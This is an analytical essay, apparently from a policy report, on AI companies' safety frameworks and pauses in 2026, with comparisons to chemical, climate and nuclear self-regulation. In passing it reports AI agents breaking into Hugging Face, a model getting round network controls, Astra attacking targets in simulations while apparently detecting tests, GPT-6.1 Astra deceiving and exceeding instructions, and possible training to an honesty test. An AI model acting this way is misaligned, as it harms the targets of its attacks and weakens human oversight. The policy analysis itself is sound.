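OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that rating for its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. According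 to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*, this was one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security concerns.

By then OpenAI was already dealing with its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, which involved other models. The two problems led to overlapping restrictions:

| Event in 2026 | What OpenAI held back |
|---|---|
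| July: agents break into Hugging Face | Model use in research clusters that involved running code or reaching the internet; then, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on models intended for release |
| 7 August: Astra may be Critical | Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements |
| Both of the above | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August |
| 1 September: Astra is Critical | Advanced cyber features, except for a small group of testers |
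| 20 September: a model in training gets round network controls | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| Late September: GPT-6.1 Astra does badly on alignment tests | The model's planned October release |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by having its attempts scored. The 11-day figure comes from ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the account of its practices that OpenAI published in November.

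OpenAI's August pause was narrower than the halt to further development that its framework had promised. The company introduced its new controls as steps to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". In the company's defence, it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and it specified stricter controls on the same day that it raised the possibility. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The first Critical model therefore went from a possible rating to clearance for release in 25 days, and OpenAI never announced a complete stop to its development.

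The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. A less prominent promise in the framework is more relevant to the events of August. OpenAI promised that if a system seemed likely to cross a threshold, it would start work on safeguards before making a formal decision, and it apparently did so.

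OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the restrictions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covered. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse, and that a flagged task would stop if the customer was using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface.

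OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on its own tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

Four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute published less comforting results. It found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The result is hard to interpret because the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI and the institute ran different tests, so the institute's findings do not prove that the safeguards were inadequate,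 but they do show how much a judgement of adequacy depends on who makes it.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, never reached customers. According to Jackson, OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI did not lose its whole investment, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

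### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, before it had any reason to think that Astra was Critical. The September halt also followed an incident rather than a test result. Both decisions can be explained without a capability threshold, because a company whose models have just broken into other people's computers has obvious reasons to stop and find out why.

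Under its framework, OpenAI should arguably have acted sooner. The framework already required protection against misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. It is debatable whether an evaluation counts as internal use. The framework also described the danger of a model escaping its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. But OpenAI disclosed in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and it extended the monitoring only after the break-in.

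The August restrictions on Astra itself make a better case for the framework. Astra had not attacked anyone, but OpenAI acted within a day of the evaluation result, used the framework's definition of Critical to explain why, and added a monitoring requirement that applied only to Astra. Without a threshold, the company might have spent weeks debating whether the results were serious enough to act on. However, it made this decision less than a month after the break-in, when any new model with better hacking skills would have worried it. OpenAI might have responded much less strongly under the same clause in a year without such an incident.

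The framework's influence on the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. The framework has no threshold for deception. Its nearest provision says that if a model undermines its own safeguards and has High or Critical abilities in a tracked category, the safeguards must still work. That provision would have supported a decision not to release GPT-6.1. But "the bar" that the model missed does not correspond to any published number, so an outsider with the test results could not have predicted the decision.

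Fines for breaking the framework probably mattered little. The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contrasts this with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion at the time. Other legal risks may have mattered more. A hacking victim can sue the developer of the AI involved whether or not it has a framework, and OpenAI already faced a legal complaint over whether it had followed its framework for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

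Public pressure grew during the year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described increased scrutiny of all the leading developers in August. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed slower development within nine hours of Amodei's essay of 12 September. With congressional elections 51 days away, Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the statements were either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies being regulated.

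These statements came too late to explain what OpenAI did in August. They may well have affected the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later, because releasing a model with poor alignment results would have made Sam Altman's endorsement look empty. If so, the promise that influenced OpenAI was a recent public statement rather than the framework. Jackson expected sceptics to call the cancellation a publicity stunt. He thought publicity was unlikely to be the only motive, since many people in the industry sincerely fear the technology and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

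### Late and missing safety information

OpenAI lost weeks of research by holding back. Publishing a safety report is a much smaller burden, yet companies have sometimes launched models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had signed the White House commitments, which included publishing reports on significant new models. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for such a report, and said that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

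Both answers depend on a label that the company chooses. An "experimental" model can still have many users, and "frontier" has no fixed boundary. OpenAI's updated framework, dated the day after GPT-4.1's release, promises to publish results for "major deployments", another term the company can interpret for itself. GPT-4.1 may have added little risk, and a full report on every small update would waste effort. But readers cannot check whether a model is harmless if the company withholds the tests on the grounds that it is.

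A similar dispute arose over an update to Google's Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. On 12 February 2026, the updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework called for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reports that the group asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch.

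A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. This is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have done the safety work and only failed to publish it.

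xAI's case is clearer. The draft it had at the Seoul deadline consisted largely of placeholders. The draft promised a revision within three months, and that date also passed without a public explanation. The fuller version appeared in August. It contained an unusually precise rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe.

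According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. xAI then released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, one point under the limit. The lower score could reflect real progress on honesty or training aimed at the test, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

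Because the rule was precise, the problem was visible within a week, whereas nobody outside Google can settle the argument about Deep Think. The release still went ahead, apparently because no penalty was large enough to deter the company, even though detection was almost certain.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had protected Claude Opus 4. The old policy applied to Anthropic's models whatever other developers did, except for a clause on rivals with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

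Some promises to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation when safeguards fall short | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
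| Every relevant rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, but Anthropic might lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to do so but does not necessarily promise a delay.

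The second row resembles company A's promise to pause only while B does, which worked because A could see what B was doing. But Anthropic needs "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, and it concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. The promise no longer exists in the last row, which covers the situation in which people most feared a race.

Anthropic replaced the old rules with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all important AI development work and have AI search them for signs of sabotage or theft. Another is to find more weaknesses through internal testing than all participants in the company's bug bounty find combined. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will grade its own progress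 openly. It also says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it failed to reach it.

The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. Each report must describe the dangers and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose where practice departed from the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

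Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, would then read a nearly complete version and publish their criticism. Anthropic asks them to do so within 30 days.

An outsider will probably learn more from a Risk Report than from the old policy, under which a model either met a standard or did not. But the report explains a decision the company has already made or is about to make, while the old policy let an outsider say beforehand what the decision should be.

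### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

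In its announcement, the company gave three further reasons. First, the thresholds were ambiguous, so crossing one did little to persuade other companies or governments that the danger was real. Second, political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more advanced models alone. It cited RAND, a research institute, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

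Anthropic could have kept the word "pause" and made its future standards easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also pointed to the old version's achievements, including the ASL-3 safeguards, similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laws requiring companies to publish such documents. Semafor reported that one board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

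Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, gave an argument that critics find more revealing. As Gallagher quotes him, the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but Koessler and colleagues had warned of the same pressure to bias capability measurements. Removing the limit is one way to reduce that pressure, but having someone else measure the capabilities would also have reduced it and left the promise in place.

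Gallagher replies that the requirements were right and failed because they applied only to Anthropic. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate anything that held back returns. The prediction looks good but does not quite describe what happened, because Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to pause. The company said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

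Amending a promise early and explaining why is better than rewriting a threshold after a model has crossed it, because others have a chance to respond. Anthropic's early change also means nobody will ever know whether it would have paused. Kydland and Prescott's problem usually appears when the time to act arrives, but a company that sees that time coming has a strong reason to change the rule beforehand.

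Williams and Freund cautiously sided with Anthropic. They thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. They also valued the new reports, although these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

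Anthropic had already changed the policy in October 2024, when it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to as much as six because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. Revisions then became more frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The July version still included the roadmap, the Risk Reports and the appendix on competitors.

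### A delay without a promise

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that initial training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research.

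The company used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to build more secure computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

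That remark also makes it unlikely that the appendix on competitors required the delay, since a company only a few months ahead might not count as having a significant lead. Anthropic seems to have raised its standard and then waited to meet it, without having promised to do either. The pause for January contains a new condition. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition is loose because only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied.

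Whether the delay was a sacrifice is debatable. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and the delay ties up people and computers that could have been used to build a product. But Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which added well over $100 billion to its market value. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign of quality, expected regulation to follow and favour the company, or reacted to something else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company also faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Their opinion could matter to Anthropic because it recruits many of its staff from among them.

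### What selected cases can show about cause

These cases are not a fair sample of what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own pauses and chose how to explain them. If a company looks at ambiguous results and quietly decides that its model is below the threshold, outsiders have no case to study. The same is true when a team abandons a risky project early because it knows the framework would block it. Missing the first kind of case makes frameworks look better than they are, missing the second makes them look worse, and nobody knows which kind is more common.

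When a company has several reasons to pause, even a well-documented pause is weak evidence that its safety framework was the cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI would have restricted Astra with 90 percent probability if its framework had real force, and with 70 percent probability if only the break-in and public pressure mattered. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance that the framework mattered at about 56 percent after seeing the restrictions. If the restrictions had come in a year without incidents, the second probability might have been 10 percent, and the chance that the framework mattered would rise to 90 percent.

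Details that only one explanation predicts are therefore more useful evidence than the pause. Fear of more break-ins explains why OpenAI tightened its security in August, but not why it acted on the morning after a particular evaluation of a model that had done nothing wrong. General concern about bioterrorism explains why Anthropic wanted some protection for Claude Opus 4, but it explains less well why the company had safeguards ready that matched a standard it had written earlier. In both cases the framework probably affected when and how the company acted. There is less reason to think it made the company give up something it would otherwise have kept.

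Failures are easier to interpret than successes because they don't require guessing what would have happened without the promise. xAI released a model that scored 71.9 percent against a limit of 50 percent. Unless one accepts the company's exemption for coding models, this shows that publishing a clear limit was not enough to make xAI keep to it.

Anthropic offers the nearest thing to a comparison of how a company acts with and without a promise. It had a duty to pause until February 2026, and it delayed training in November, when that duty no longer applied. The delay shows that a company can hold back when no pre-commitment requires it, but not that the old promise was useless. By November the company also faced far more public attention, new shareholders and a more alarming set of incidents. Separating these influences would require records from before each decision, such as managers'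 planned launch date, the options they considered and the reasons they gave one another. An embedded evaluator could ask for those records while the decision was still open.

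## What studies of self-regulation in other industries found

Researchers can rarely compare AI companies that made a promise with similar companies that did not, so the White House compliance scores could not show what the promises achieved. They can make this comparison in the chemical industry, because US law makes thousands of plants report their pollution whether or not their owners have joined the industry's safety programme. Most results from other industries are discouraging for voluntary promises, but those on chemical accidents and nuclear power are better and give some idea of when such promises work.

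### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. The main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that it launched in 1989 and made a condition of membership.

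The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. When King and Lenox published the first large test of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

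King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each plant, they weighted the emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with that expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their branch of the industry. This makes sense because the programme had no penalties, so a heavy polluter gained respectability by joining and risked little. After 1990, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. In absolute terms, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before 1990, and members only about 2 points faster.

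The main weakness of this result is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways. If members reported their emissions more carefully, for example, they would have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox tried to remove these differences by comparing each company only with its own earlier record, and the gap was then too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But that comparison relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their results give no sign that the programme reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

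Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They used the circumstances of a company's other plants, which could make it more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. For example, pressure from officials in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but would not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emitted. Across 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of decline.

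This method fails if companies spread what they learn. If Dow's engineers took a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of membership. The estimate also changed a lot between versions of the study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found no reduction on average, though some calculations of air pollution relative to plant size showed increases of 7 to 9 percent.

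The draft also reports that, before any adjustment, members cut this measure by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, while non-members cut it by only 2.6 percent. Those figures alone would suggest that Responsible Care was a success. The unfavourable conclusion therefore depends on the statistical adjustments, and the 15.9 percent figure is less certain than the general finding that careful comparisons did not show a benefit.

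### Accidents and outside certification

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. This smaller estimate still implied savings of $180 million a year.

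The larger estimate assumes that pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making companies join. That is debatable, because a company that replaces old equipment to reduce leaks may also prevent explosions. The smaller estimate does not account for differences that the researchers could not observe. Still, both methods produced estimates in the same direction.

Companies may have done better on accidents than on routine emissions because an explosion destroys their own equipment and stops production, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbours. King and Lenox had suggested that an industry programme can spread good practice without penalties if the practice also benefits the company. If that is the explanation, AI companies should find it easier to keep promises to protect their model weights, which are valuable property, than promises to prevent misuse that mostly hurts people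 outside the company.

Responsible Care eventually got the outside checks its critics wanted. The association announced certification in 2002, launched it in 2005 and required every member to complete an audit by the end of 2007, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Andrew King was hopeful about the programme's future. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

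Later studies do not support this. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after certification at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

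Both studies could have missed a real improvement. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved before the "after" period began. Anything else that affected members differently after 2005 would also distort the comparison.

Certification might have achieved little because auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution rather than how much it polluted. Anthropic likewise limited its promised audits to procedural compliance. Procedural audits can still be useful, though. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites two of the more systematic studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than others.

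Members benefited from Responsible Care whether or not they polluted less. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the industry created the programme. Early rewards like these make promises tempting to break later. The inspection findings also suggest that regulators may be less strict with a company because it has joined a programme, even if the programme tends to attract heavier polluters.

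### Surveillance and threats

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 to compare US industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act but faced different kinds of enforcement. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it.

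The finding on threats seems to contradict King and Lenox, who concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Both could be right if companies keep promises for different reasons than they make them. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular threat loses that reason to keep it when the threat goes away, while one that expects regular inspections has a reason to behave well every year. Short and Toffel emphasise motives, arguing that some kinds of enforcement can weaken an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply.

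The main difficulty is that regulators tend to threaten the facilities they suspect, which may be the least likely to keep a promise anyway. A researcher can adjust for a facility's past violations, but not for everything an inspector knows about it. The result is therefore weak evidence against threats. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

The finding on surveillance is probably the more useful one for AI. It suggests that a government that gets companies to make promises at a summit and then stops monitoring them should not expect much from those promises.

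### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Responsible Care was a shared code, while AI companies write their own promises and can withdraw them. Companies also set their own climate targets and can drop them. Finnair, for example, had a target for 2020, but when that year arrived, its financial statements did not mention it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair had instead set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

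Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced what happened to emissions targets at 1,041 companies. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from energy it bought. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

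| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 (61%) | 88 (8%) | 320 (31%) |
| Issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Received news coverage of the outcome | 48 | 3 | 0 |

Some companies replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, so not every disappearance hid a failure. But among the disappeared targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate from disclosed emissions, 63 percent would have been missed. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 percent happened in 2020.

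Share prices and trading volumes did not move significantly in the three days around companies' disclosures that they had missed their targets. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed them did not see significantly lower environmental ratings or more negative press coverage, and their shareholders did not file significantly more environmental proposals. Yet their ratings and coverage had improved when they announced the targets, so companies could benefit from making a promise and face almost no penalty for breaking it.

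FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. After news headlines reported that they had missed their targets, their shares fell by 4.2 and 5.8 percent relative to expected returns over roughly two weeks. Shareholders also submitted environmental proposals to both companies in the next year. These two cases are weak evidence that publicity can hurt. Unfortunately, the press mostly exposed companies that had been open about their failures, since all three whose failures made the news had admitted them in their own reports.

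More targets disappeared in countries that had carbon pricing or required environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may face more pressure to meet a target, which makes dropping it less damaging than missing it. The company facing the $400 million delay had the same reason to amend its promise rather than break it.

The study has no comparison group of companies without targets, so it cannot show whether the targets reduced emissions. The 61 percent that met their targets might have made the same cuts without them. The results on investors and ratings rest on only 88 failures, so the study could have missed a modest penalty.

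The climate results suggest that monitoring AI companies requires tracking commitments that disappear as well as those that are openly missed. Counting only openly missed climate targets would have identified 88 failures and overlooked 320 companies that never said what had happened to theirs. Such a count would also miss the capability thresholds that disappeared from xAI's draft framework. However, twelve frameworks are much easier to monitor than a thousand climate targets, and several researchers already compare each new version with the last.

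### Why nuclear operators kept watch on each other

The most favourable example comes from nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. In a 1994 book that King and Lenox cite, Joseph Rees judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

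Several conditions helped:

- **Shared liability.** Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must all contribute to a common fund if the damage from one accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Each company therefore has money at stake in how its neighbours run their reactors. Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other*.
- **Peer inspection.** The inspectors know how to run a reactor and are hard to fool. Responsible Care relied on companies' reports about themselves at the time King and Lenox studied it.
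- **A regulator in the background.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of an operator to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.
- **Little competition.** Regulation protected most operators from rivals, so a company that stopped a reactor for repairs did not have to fear losing its customers.

The evidence that INPO itself made reactors safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every US operator joined, so there is nobody to compare them with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say is common in concentrated industries. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Rees's detailed case study gives no reliable estimate of how many accidents the institute prevented.

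### How far the findings apply to AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. King and Lenox explain that this should help because one or two members of a small group may gain so much from the industry's good name that they will do more than their share to protect it. But AI developers are racing each other, as nuclear operators were not, so they are still tempted to break an agreement even if their small number makes it easier to reach.

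What AI companies do is much harder to observe than what chemical plants emit. Researchers could study the chemical industry only because plants had to report their emissions in a standard form, and King and Lenox thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public record shows how often each AI company's safeguards fail or who has access to its model weights. If anything, this difference makes the chemical results more worrying, because members of Responsible Care did not outperform non-members even though anyone could look up their emissions.

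The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are the closest thing AI has to INPO's inspectors, but they come from outside organisations rather than rival developers. That is probably unavoidable, since developers would not want competitors looking through their research. An industry association such as the Frontier Model Forum may also struggle to punish its members because, as King and Lenox note, antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

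AI companies seem to share a reputation only in part. Jennifer Nash, in a National Academies chapter on trade associations, observes that these associations imposed environmental codes in industries that the public thought unsafe or unable to control themselves. AI seems to fit this description, since the Hugging Face break-in brought scrutiny to every leading developer, not only OpenAI. However, most people could not tell one chemical company from another, whereas customers and investors do distinguish between AI companies, as their reactions to the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

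An AI company may therefore profit from being safer than its rivals, an incentive that chemical companies mostly lacked. It also has less reason to help a careless rival improve. Even a fully shared reputation is a poor substitute for shared liability, because companies can protect a reputation with advertising. King and Lenox thought this was a basic weakness of Responsible Care, whose members had organised to save the industry's image and could improve it without reducing pollution.

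AI frameworks change faster than the chemical industry's programme, which makes them harder to evaluate. Responsible Care's members renew their certificates every three years, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in about that time. Economists needed more than a decade of data to judge the chemical programme, and the association redesigned it before most of their results appeared. A similar study of AI frameworks would probably describe documents and models that companies had replaced long ago.

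### Voluntary practice as preparation for law

Promises that companies do not reliably keep might still help legislators write better rules. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster and AI policy writer Peter Wildeford gives the example of early airlines, which adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations. These later became the foundation of formal US regulation. He expects AI to follow the same course. Companies will write their own policies, and governments and industry will agree on broad goals. The practices that work will become normal, and legislators can then make them compulsory for everyone. Like METR and Karnofsky, he sees voluntary policies as a way to test whether a rule is workable.

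In the chemical industry, voluntary practice and law converged. According to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite, government rules covered 13 percent of the original activities in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. The figures don't show that officials copied the program's codes, since the codes and the rules could both have been responses to the Bhopal disaster.

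Aviation is a limited precedent for self-regulation because much of the industry's experience came under binding rules. Congress introduced federal licensing of pilots and aircraft in 1926, only 12 years after the first scheduled airline flight, and regulators revised the rules as they learned from crashes.

Wildeford raises two objections to his own argument. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems can go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. People could also learn from disasters in older industries. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but people might not survive a large enough AI catastrophe to pass laws in response. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good place to start and will probably have to become binding.

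Legislators can learn from voluntary practice that companies are able to follow a rule, but not whether the rule reduces harm. In the chemical studies, companies followed codes for years without demonstrably reducing pollution. A legislature that turned those codes into law would have known that companies could comply, but the law might not have reduced pollution either.

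## What happens when law enforces a company's own framework

California law requires each large AI developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, and the state's attorney general can sue any company that does not. Legislators therefore don't have to decide which tests and safeguards work, and companies can update the rules as they learn. But each company can also decide how strict its rules are.

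### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework.

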